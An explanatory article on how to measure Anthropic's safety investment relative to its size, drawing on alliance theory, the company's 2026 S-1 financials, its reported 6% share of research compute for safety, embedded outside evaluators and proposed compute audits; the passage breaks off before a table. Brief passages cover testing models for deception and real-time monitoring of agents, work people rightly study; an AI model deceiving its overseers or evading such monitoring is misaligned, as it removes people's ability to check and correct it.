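# Anthropic's investment in AI safety relative to its size

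## What counts as safety investment, and why size matters

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, still run it. According to Built In's company profile, *Anthropic*, the founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't committed enough to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before it could sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Willison (2026) found that the company's first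 charter instead referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

Neither wording commits Anthropic to spend any particular amount on safety. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the arrangement gave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic does more for safety than expected for its size therefore has to decide what to count.

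### Building the technology one fears

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its fullest early justification for building the technology anyway is *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

Anthropic argued that because AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, progress will probably continue whoever takes part. Nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and Anthropic held that research on this problem needs the most capable models of the day. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how the methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably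 require large models. Renting access to another developer's models isn't enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or alter its training need to have developed it themselves. Anthropic therefore saw a need for an institution that both works with large models and puts safety first.

Anthropic admitted that research meant to make AI safe may speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and called the choice between that and falling far behind a balancing act. Critics doubt that it can manage this. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes on the essay, objected that it doesn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, concerns the more specific charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that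 they would release only "second-best" models, then released models that the company described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

Whoever is right about the acceleration, the argument justifies another frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day) only if that developer puts safety first. Outsiders can test whether it does. If Anthropic devoted no larger a share of its resources to safety than its rivals do, the world would have gained little besides another competitor.

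### Who pays for a common good

Safety is partly a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit from it once someone has paid for it. If one developer publishes a method for detecting when a model is lying, its rivals can use it for free. Rivals also benefit when a developer prevents a disaster, because they avoid the public anger and emergency laws that would have followed.

The classic account of who pays for such goods comes from military history. In 1965 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser were at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Zeckhauser (2015) recalled in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that their task was to find an argument to persuade the United States' NATO allies to spend more on defence. Instead, they found that the allies were spending about as much as one should expect.

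*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that are identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income. Any force that either one raises protects both. Suppose they start by paying in proportion to their size, so that Big Atlantis buys twice as much defence as Little Atlantis. Each country keeps buying as long as another unit is worth more to it than the unit costs. Another unit costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, because it protects twice as many people there. The proportional split therefore can't last, because either Big Atlantis wants to buy more or Little Atlantis wants to buy less and rely on its ally. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores how past spending reduces a country's desire for more, Little Atlantis ends up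 paying nothing. The alliance as a whole also buys too little defence, because each country ignores the benefit to its ally when deciding how much to buy.

The evidence from NATO fitted, though loosely. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent was 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level but weak enough to allow many exceptions.

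Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the biggest developers will devote the largest proportion of their resources to safety and that smaller ones will rely on what the big ones publish. The model allows for exceptions in which a small company contributes more than its share, and two of them are relevant to Anthropic.

One is a member that cares more about the common good. By a "larger" ally Olson and Zeckhauser meant, strictly, one that places a higher absolute value on that good. Income is the usual cause, but geography, history or ideology can have the same effect, and of two equally rich allies the more worried one will pay more. For Anthropic, the relevant preferences would be the founders', which still carry legal weight. Under the structure that Anthropic set out for its sale of shares, a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders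 generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which ought to weaken their profit motive somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, agreed that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, but read the filing as playing down their willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing is poor evidence on that point in either direction, because a company selling shares has every reason to sound ordinary.

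The other exception is a member that benefits privately from its contribution. Portugal had the second smallest economy of the fourteen members but spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, a higher percentage than any member except the United States, because it was also using its army to hold on to its colonies. Safety work can also benefit the company that does it. Customers prefer a model that does as they ask and does not embarrass them, and a reputation for safety has commercial value. According to the international relations website E-IR, critics of the alliance theory make a similar point about the big spenders. A large army also brings a country influence over its allies and orders for its arms industry, so not all of the heavy spending is for the alliance's benefit.

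A company that invests in safety out of concern should be willing to do work that no customer will ever pay for, publish results that help its rivals, and sometimes hold back a product. A company that acts for private gain should also do plenty of safety work, but mostly the kind that sells. We therefore can't tell the two motives apart from the total alone. Olson and Zeckhauser warned against drawing moral conclusions from their model, because the small allies and the United States were all following their own interests.

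The comparison with NATO is imperfect because, as Olson and Zeckhauser themselves noted, allies want each other to survive, whereas firms in a market may gain when a rival fails. A developer that spends on safety while its competitors spend on sales risks losing ground to them. The temptation to free-ride is therefore stronger among AI companies than it was among allies, which makes it more surprising when a small company resists it.

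### Kinds of safety work

People use "AI safety" to refer to different activities. Seven kinds come up often, and a company has its own reasons to fund nearly all of them.

| Kind of work | What it involves | What the company itself may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend | Models that customers find more useful |
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer | A possible way of finding and repairing faults |
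| Testing for dangerous abilities | Checking whether a model could, for instance, help to build a weapon or deceive its overseers | Early warning of trouble after release |
| Safeguards | Running the filters, monitoring and enforcement that stop customers from misusing a model | Less abuse of the product and less legal exposure |
| Security of model weights | Keeping thieves from copying the numbers that make up a trained model | Protection of its most valuable property |
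| Study of social effects | Measuring bias, effects on work and the ways people use AI | Knowledge of its users, and some publicity |
| Policy | Advising governments and arguing for particular laws | Influence over rules that bind its rivals as well |

The research programme Anthropic described in 2023 covered the first three and the study of social effects. Its plans for testing included training bad traits such as deception into models too small to do any harm, to see how the traits develop. Safeguards, security and policy are closer to running a company than to research. A count that includes them, down to every engineer who blocks fraudulent accounts, will be far higher than a count of people studying deception in models.

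Even within research, it is hard to draw a line around safety work, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. If the raters prefer answers that follow the user's instructions and decline to help with crimes, the model learns to do both. This makes the model safer, since it does what people want more often. It also makes the model much easier to sell, because a raw model that continues text in any direction makes a poor assistant.

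In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field disagreed about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was "really" safety research, and said that it was. The company divided its research into three groups: capabilities, which makes models better at everything; alignment capabilities, which develops methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless; and alignment science, which checks whether those methods work. It put RLHF in the second group. Anthropic argued that later methods could not have existed without RLHF, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback that another AI gives according to written principles. It also argued that more honest models can help with safety research, and that other developers may invest more in safety once they see that it makes models more valuable.

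These are good reasons for calling the work useful to safety, but they do not show that paying for it is a contribution beyond the ordinary. A developer with no interest in the common good would still have trained its chatbot this way, because the chatbot would hardly sell otherwise. Asking what an indifferent company would have done is a helpful test, but it does not always separate ordinary spending from contributions to the common good. An indifferent company would also guard its model weights, though less carefully than one that worried about what a thief might do with them, and only the extra care counts as a contribution. No published account could separate out that extra care.

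Anthropic's case for its own existence would widen the definition further. If safety research requires frontier models, then the cost of training them can be counted as a cost of safety research, and nearly everything the company spends is safety investment. That definition is too broad for comparing companies. A more useful one counts the people, computing power and money a company spends on making AI systems safe, plus the income it gives up for that purpose. Anthropic had the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and says it chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Any income it gave up by waiting counts as safety investment under this definition, though nobody can say how much that was.

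### Two measures

Two formulas turn such counts into something comparable. The first is

safety share = safety investment ÷ the company's total in the same unit

so that safety staff go over all staff, and computing power for safety over all the computing power that goes to research. The second sets the company beside its competitors:

relative contribution = the company's safety share ÷ the safety share of all frontier developers together

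A value above 1 means the company invests more than its proportional share in safety. The value also equals the company's share of the industry's safety investment divided by its share of the industry as a whole, so a company with a tenth of the industry's staff and a fifth of its safety staff scores 2.

The following table uses invented figures for a company that grows tenfold in four years, with two scenarios for its rivals over the same period.

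| Invented example | Company's staff | Its safety staff | Safety share | All developers' staff | All safety staff | Safety share of all | Relative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 4 |
| Year 5, rivals keep pace | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 2 |
| Year 5, rivals fall behind | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 20,000 | 400 | 2% | 5 |

The company has five times as many safety staff in year 5 as in year 1, and could truthfully announce this. But its safety share has halved because it hired salespeople and engineers faster. How it now compares with the other companies depends on what they did. If their safety work kept pace with their growth, the company still does more than its proportion, but its lead has shrunk. If they neglected safety, its relative contribution has risen even though its own share fell.

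A company's safety share can fall without its commitment weakening. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes much the same work whether a thousand customers use it or a hundred million, so a growing company can test as thoroughly as before with a smaller part of its staff. Safeguards take more work as customers increase, because there is more misuse to catch. The alliance theory suggests that the share should rise with size, because a bigger company has more to lose from a disaster. Anthropic is no longer small. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put its value at more than $2 trillion for part of its first day of trading. If its safety share has nevertheless fallen, the reason could be that some safety work doesn't grow with the company, or that concern for safety weakened as the company took on thousands of new people.

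The boundary problem affects relative contribution less than safety share. Suppose half of the 200 safety staff in year 5 were working on RLHF. Excluding them would cut the safety share from 10% to 5%, but if the same exclusion also halved every other developer's count, the relative contribution would not change. This holds only if every developer counts safety staff in the same way. The maximum possible relative contribution also falls as a company's share of the industry's staff grows. A company with a tenth of the staff could in principle reach 10 by employing every safety researcher in the industry, while a company with half of the staff could not exceed 2.

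## How fast Anthropic has grown: revenue, compute and staff

Calculating safety's share of Anthropic's resources requires company-wide totals. Before Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, outsiders had to guess at these from leaks and press reports. The filing included audited accounts for past years and unaudited ones for the first half of 2026, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter.

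### Revenue and the cost of compute

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing (Parekh, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was 3.7 times as much as in the whole of 2025, although growth from the previous quarter slowed to 47%, after revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter.

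The company's largest expense is compute, or computing power, which appears in the accounts as "compute and infrastructure".

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $7.326 billion | 160% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | about $3.39 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | about $5.56 billion | 48% |
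| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | $8.945 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | about $9.84 billion | 58% |

The 2023 compute figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The 2025 figure comes from an analysis of the S-1 on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), and the half-year total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The quarterly amounts are estimates based on growth rates from the filings, as reported in Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). Compute costs rose 64% from the first quarter to the second and 77% from the second to the third.

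Anthropic's compute costs were 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as Parekh reported. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion for that quarter. Huxiu applied the 48% to the whole first half of the year, but its own figures for that period give 55%. The second quarter was the only one in which compute cost less than half of revenue, and the share rose again in the next quarter.

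Part of that increase came from higher prices. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on capacity under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts. This spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. Compute spending is therefore a poor measure of how much Anthropic's computing changed from one quarter to the next, and a safety team's share of the bill could change even if the team got the same number of chips.

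Comparisons with later years will be even harder. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like investments and spread the cost. The same number of chips could therefore result in a different expense for the year.

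### Research and safety in the accounts

The compute figures must include both research and serving customers. Anthropic had $41 million of sales in 2023 and can hardly have spent $433 million on serving customers, so most of that year's compute spending must have gone to developing models. By 2026, revenue was in the billions and came mostly from usage-based charges, so serving customers must have accounted for a large part of compute spending.

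Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Anthropic's compute goes to each kind of work. According to Huxiu, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD interchangeably, and its own scheduling software sends each job wherever it gets the best value. Much of the hardware therefore has no fixed purpose. Anthropic could still record how many hours each kind of work used, but outsiders would see those records only if Anthropic published them.

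Developers charge for most use by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. If Anthropic published the number of tokens it processed for customers and the cost of processing each one, outsiders could also estimate the split by multiplying the two and subtracting the result from the compute bill, which would leave roughly the cost of research. But Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic reports neither token volumes nor costs per token, nor how much of its contracted capacity is in use. They want the SEC to require such figures from AI developers under common definitions, as it does for barrels of oil. They are concerned with whether investors can judge the return on this capacity, but the missing figures also prevent anyone from estimating research compute from the accounts.

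Anthropic's S-1 describes an investment loop in which growing use of Claude funds further frontier research. Mowshowitz read the core of the business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic expects it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. These descriptions of strategy include no figure for research or for the part of it that concerns safety. The compute line doesn't isolate safety work either, so evidence on how Anthropic divides its research compute has to come from other disclosures.

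### Staff

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Earlier counts are less certain and only approximate. The usual figures are 85 at the start of 2023, about 300 late that year and 1,035 in September 2024.

Anthropic's headcount in September 2025 can be estimated from its revenue per employee. Huxiu, citing the filing, reported that this rose from $1.4 million in that month to more than $6.6 million a year later. The later figure matches revenue for the preceding twelve months, about $35.3 billion, divided by 5,300 employees. Revenue in the twelve months to September 2025 was between $2.6 billion and $2.9 billion, so the same calculation gives about 2,000 employees. Anthropic's staff therefore roughly doubled in the year to September 2025 and grew to more than two and a half times that size in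 the following year, which is consistent with the earlier counts.

Published staff counts for early 2026 conflict, and the speed of hiring would explain much of the difference. Growing from about 2,000 people to 5,300 in twelve months means adding about 275 a month, so two correct counts taken three months apart would differ by more than 800. Counts can also differ in whether they include contractors. Any estimate of the share of staff working on safety in those months needs safety and total headcounts from the same date, or it will be off by a wide margin.

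Headcount may also be becoming a less reliable measure of how much research Anthropic does, on safety or anything else, because models may be doing more of the work. In the November amendment, Rijo found a new warning to investors that Anthropic might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

### How fast safety investment had to grow

Safety's share of a total stays constant only if safety investment grows as fast as that total. Anthropic's revenue, compute and staff grew at very different rates. The 2026 revenue and compute figures in the table below are third-quarter figures multiplied by four.

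| Total | 2023 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $67.8 billion a year | about 1,650-fold |
| Compute and infrastructure | $433 million | $39.3 billion a year | about 90-fold |
| Staff | about 300 (late in the year) | 5,300 | about 18-fold |

Suppose 60 of Anthropic's 300 staff in late 2023 worked on safety (the 60 is invented). To keep that 20% share, Anthropic would have needed 1,060 safety staff by September 2026, almost tripling the team every year. If the team had instead grown in line with revenue, it would now number 99,000, nearly nineteen times the size of the whole company. No developer could keep its safety staff in proportion to revenue through growth like this. It could keep its safety spending in proportion only by spending on something other than people, which in practice means compute.

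In the milder case of 2024 to 2025, revenue rose about twelvefold, while staff roughly doubled between September 2024 and September 2025. If Anthropic had spent 10% of its 2024 revenue on safety, or $39 million, it would have needed to spend $459 million in 2025 to keep the same percentage. If it had tripled its safety team over that year, the team's share of staff would have risen by half, but its cost as a share of revenue, at the same pay, would have fallen by three quarters. A company or its critics could therefore easily pick an accurate figure that is flattering or damaging.

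For safety compute the reason is visible in the arithmetic:

safety compute ÷ revenue = (safety compute ÷ research compute) × (research compute ÷ all compute) × (all compute ÷ revenue)

Of the three fractions on the right, the accounts give only the last, compute spending divided by revenue. It fell from 10.56 in 2023 to 1.60 in 2025 and 0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had always given safety 10% of its research compute and research half of all compute, safety compute would have cost 53% of revenue in 2023, 8% in 2025 and 2.4% in the second quarter of 2026, even though the company's priorities had not changed. The figure would have risen to 2.9% in the third quarter because compute became more expensive and sales grew more slowly. If customers had meanwhile used more of the compute, leaving research a third instead of half, the second-quarter figure would have been 1.6%,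 with safety still getting 10% of research compute.

A fall in safety spending as a share of revenue is therefore not, by itself, evidence that Anthropic came to care less about safety. A steady share of research spending wouldn't settle the question either. If research shrinks relative to the rest of the company, safety's steady share of research becomes a smaller share of the company as a whole. That matters because Anthropic influences the world through the models it sells as well as the ones it studies.

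The right total to compare safety work against depends on the kind of work. Research compute and research staff are sensible totals for alignment research and testing, but not for safeguards, because that workload rises with the number of customers. Anthropic estimated in the S-1 that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion on first-half revenue alone. Tully notes that the number of businesses bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September. A safeguards team whose share of research spending stayed the same through that year would have fallen far behind its workload.

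Revenue is also a poor measure of what a young company can afford. Olson and Zeckhauser compared defence spending with national product because a country pays for its army mostly out of what it produces, but Anthropic paid for its early work with investors' money. Parekh reports that by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In 2023 the company could afford far more safety research than its $41 million of sales would suggest, so a figure such as "half of revenue" would have meant little.

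Safety spending in dollars is better compared with operating cost, the total the company spends on running itself, which equals revenue plus the operating loss. Operating cost was about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and $17.0 billion in the first half of 2026. It grew about fivefold while revenue grew fourteenfold, so safety spending could have fallen by nearly two thirds as a share of revenue and still have kept its share of costs. The much larger net loss, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, would be a misleading total because about $72.4 billion of it is a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which rose in value on paper as the company became more valuable.

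### Whether Anthropic is still a small developer

Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so Anthropic was now the larger of the two by valuation, though the two-month gap makes the comparison rough.

The share sale increased Anthropic's value further. As late as November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News called a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The shares closed at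 just over $97 on the first day of trading, up 17%, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

The $1.5 trillion press figure depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) used the share counts in the second amendment to the filing, which gave 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the sale. At $83 each, those would be worth $1.09 trillion. Adding the options and stock awards also listed there brings the total to about $1.32 trillion. The press figure is higher, presumably because it includes other shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. Even the lowest of the three figures exceeds OpenAI's March valuation, though valuations have risen quickly since then and OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public.

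The comparison is less lopsided by recent revenue. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked audited statement that the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's revenue that year was about a third of OpenAI's, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than OpenAI's for all of 2025. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling. Google and Meta, which also develop frontier models, remain much larger by revenue and staff.

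Anthropic is no longer small financially. It still has fairly few employees for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, at 5,300, and it was small in every respect in 2023, when it made most of its early claims about safety. Its growth changes what we should expect of it, because the alliance theory predicts that the largest members will contribute more than their proportional share. Spending a share of its resources on safety that would have been generous three years ago would now be only what Anthropic's interests require, unless its rivals do much less.

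Anthropic is wealthy but can't spend freely. Its first S-1 filing left the total of its compute commitments blank, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The amendment a week later put all its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about 23 times its annualized compute spending in the third quarter. The payments extend over many years, but Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so most of its near-term costs are already fixed. Tully counted $630 billion of the agreements in the original filing and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. The company has to keep selling to pay those bills, so holding back a product for the sake of safety costs it more than it did in 2022, when it kept the first version of Claude to itself.

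## How much research compute goes to safety

Anthropic's accounts don't separate safety work from the rest of its compute spending, but the company has published one estimate. In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety research.

Anthropic published the estimate on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also reported how much AI research AI itself carries out (Claude led about 26% of it in August) and how well people oversee AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to slow down together. Such an agreement would need some quantity that outsiders can check, and Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in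 Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Developers might, for instance, reserve part of their compute for safety or limit how much of it AI research agents can use.

### How Anthropic sorted the work

Anthropic divided the compute it used for AI research and development that week into safety research and everything else. This total excludes the compute used to run Claude for customers, so safety research received less than 6% of the company's total compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety did not count as safety research. Anthropic also left out a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Both choices lower the percentage, so the company calls it conservative.

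The rule for mixed work probably excludes a lot of research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Anthropic defended as safety research in 2023, makes Claude both safer and more useful, so it presumably falls outside the 6%. The research that is counted should be closer to the core of the field, such as interpretability and tests for deception.

Outside researchers who have tried to write such rules separate safety from capabilities work in much the same way. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than let one that advances capabilities pass as safety, because a company under a limit has a reason to relabel its projects. They say the simplest definition without loopholes would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they rejected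 it partly because it would leave no compute that a company could spend freely on safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if the same work also helps safety.

Under a strict version of this rule, 6% would be a minimum. But Anthropic applied the rule to its own projects, and many of those decisions would be matters of judgement. For example, a tool that shows why a model makes a certain mistake might help to catch deception, but it might also help to build a better model. A lenient version of the rule would count that project as safety research, and the percentage alone doesn't show how strictly Anthropic applied the rule.

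Leaving out the classifiers could matter as much as the treatment of mixed work. In an invented example from Dean and Larsen, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. The "other research" is 5.9% of all research compute (4 ÷ 68), very close to Anthropic's figure. Adding the classifiers to both numbers raises the share to 11% (8 ÷ 72). Anthropic's classifiers may use more or less than in the example, but the company monitors on a large scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by agents in August and found that its real-time monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000.

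### The disputed 12%

Anthropic also published a figure of about 12% for the same week, and press reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* interpreted it as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research. IT之家 interpreted it as safety's share of the compute used by AI-driven research, compared with 6% of research compute overall.

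On EconoTimes' reading, the 12% would show how much compute Anthropic has handed to AI agents, which a limit on such agents would need to measure, but it has no direct bearing on safety investment. On IT之家's reading, AI-driven projects could have used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because safety research inside those projects can't exceed all safety research. If they used a quarter, they would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points. The other three quarters of research compute would contain the remaining 3 points, so only 4% of it would go to safety. Anthropic would then be relying on AI considerably more for safety research than for its other research.

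IT之家 also reports that Anthropic called both percentages conservative because they leave out mixed work. That would make sense if both were safety shares, but leaving out mixed safety work would not lower the share of research that AI drives. EconoTimes' reading fits better with the policy ideas in the post, which included a limit on AI research agents. The reports agree on the 6%, and the calculations below use only that figure.

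### What compute can't measure

Another reason Anthropic gave for not treating 6% as the full extent of its effort is that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. This is consistent with the company's founding argument that safety research requires the most capable models of the day, because studying a model takes far less compute than training it.

Safety's share of compute also undercounts work done mainly by people. Twenty researchers who read and analyze a model's answers use almost no compute, while one engineer testing a new training method may use a great deal. The measure will improve if AI agents take over more of the research, because compute will then include work that used to be counted in salaries.

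### One week at one company

One week's figure can't show whether safety's share of research compute has risen or fallen since 2024, when Anthropic had about a fifth of its present staff. That week may also not be typical, because training runs start and stop. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, while other research uses 94 units during a large training run and 74 after the run ends and some of the chips move to serving customers. Safety's share would rise from 6% to 7.5%, although safety researchers got no more compute.

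Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate a slowdown. It doesn't appear to have repeated the compute measurement since, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published one like it. Developers have started to share other private data. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before the later stages of training. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's proposal that developers use loss to set common limits, and published Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss tracks how capable the underlying models are, so these records don't show how much compute safety teams receive.

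Nobody can therefore calculate how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety relative to its rivals. Even if a rival published a percentage, it might classify the work differently. A rival that counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety could truthfully report 20% and still do less of the work that Anthropic counted as safety. Anthropic acknowledges that comparing developers would require common methods and independent checks.

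### Letting outsiders check

In the September post, Anthropic said it would arrange such checks by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the compute share.

Anthropic has carried out part of this plan. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by October 15 it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early discussions with others. The six METR team members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR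 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's published conclusions. But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, and it soon did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers can't retrace much of the reasoning.

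That assessment concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. This shows that evaluators can get detailed access to the company's records, but it does not confirm the 6%.

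Redaction could make compute figures particularly hard to check, because Anthropic lists compute information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish. But an evaluator who had seen the records could still confirm the percentage without disclosing the number of chips.

The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, described Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators as voluntary and proposed including them in future AI legislation. Until a law requires embedded evaluators, Anthropic decides whom to admit and what they may see.

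Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that developers regularly report how they divide their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. An auditor would have to establish that the company uses the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute elsewhere. Anthropic rents capacity from several suppliers, so an auditor would need the suppliers' records as well as the company's.

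Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log every job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the code and data involved. It would convert different chips to a common unit, have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs, and estimate how much capacity was idle. It could then publish the result every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. Dean and Larsen want the report to go through a channel where false statements can be punished, first a company's safety framework under California's SB 53 law and eventually its financial disclosures. Anthropic instead published its 6% figure in a post on its website.

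Their audit is meant to enforce a slowdown, which affects how well it could measure safety work. They argue that the basic version wouldn't be robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and an error of six percentage points would hardly obscure that drop. But an error that large would be as big as Anthropic's entire safety share. The random sample of projects would help more, since experts could read the descriptions and judge whether the work was really about safety.

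### What 6% comes to in money

Anthropic spent just under $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If safety research had used 6% of that total, it would have cost about $540 million, or 3.2% of the company's operating costs for the period.

The true figure must be lower, because part of that compute served customers. The table shows how much lower for several invented research shares.

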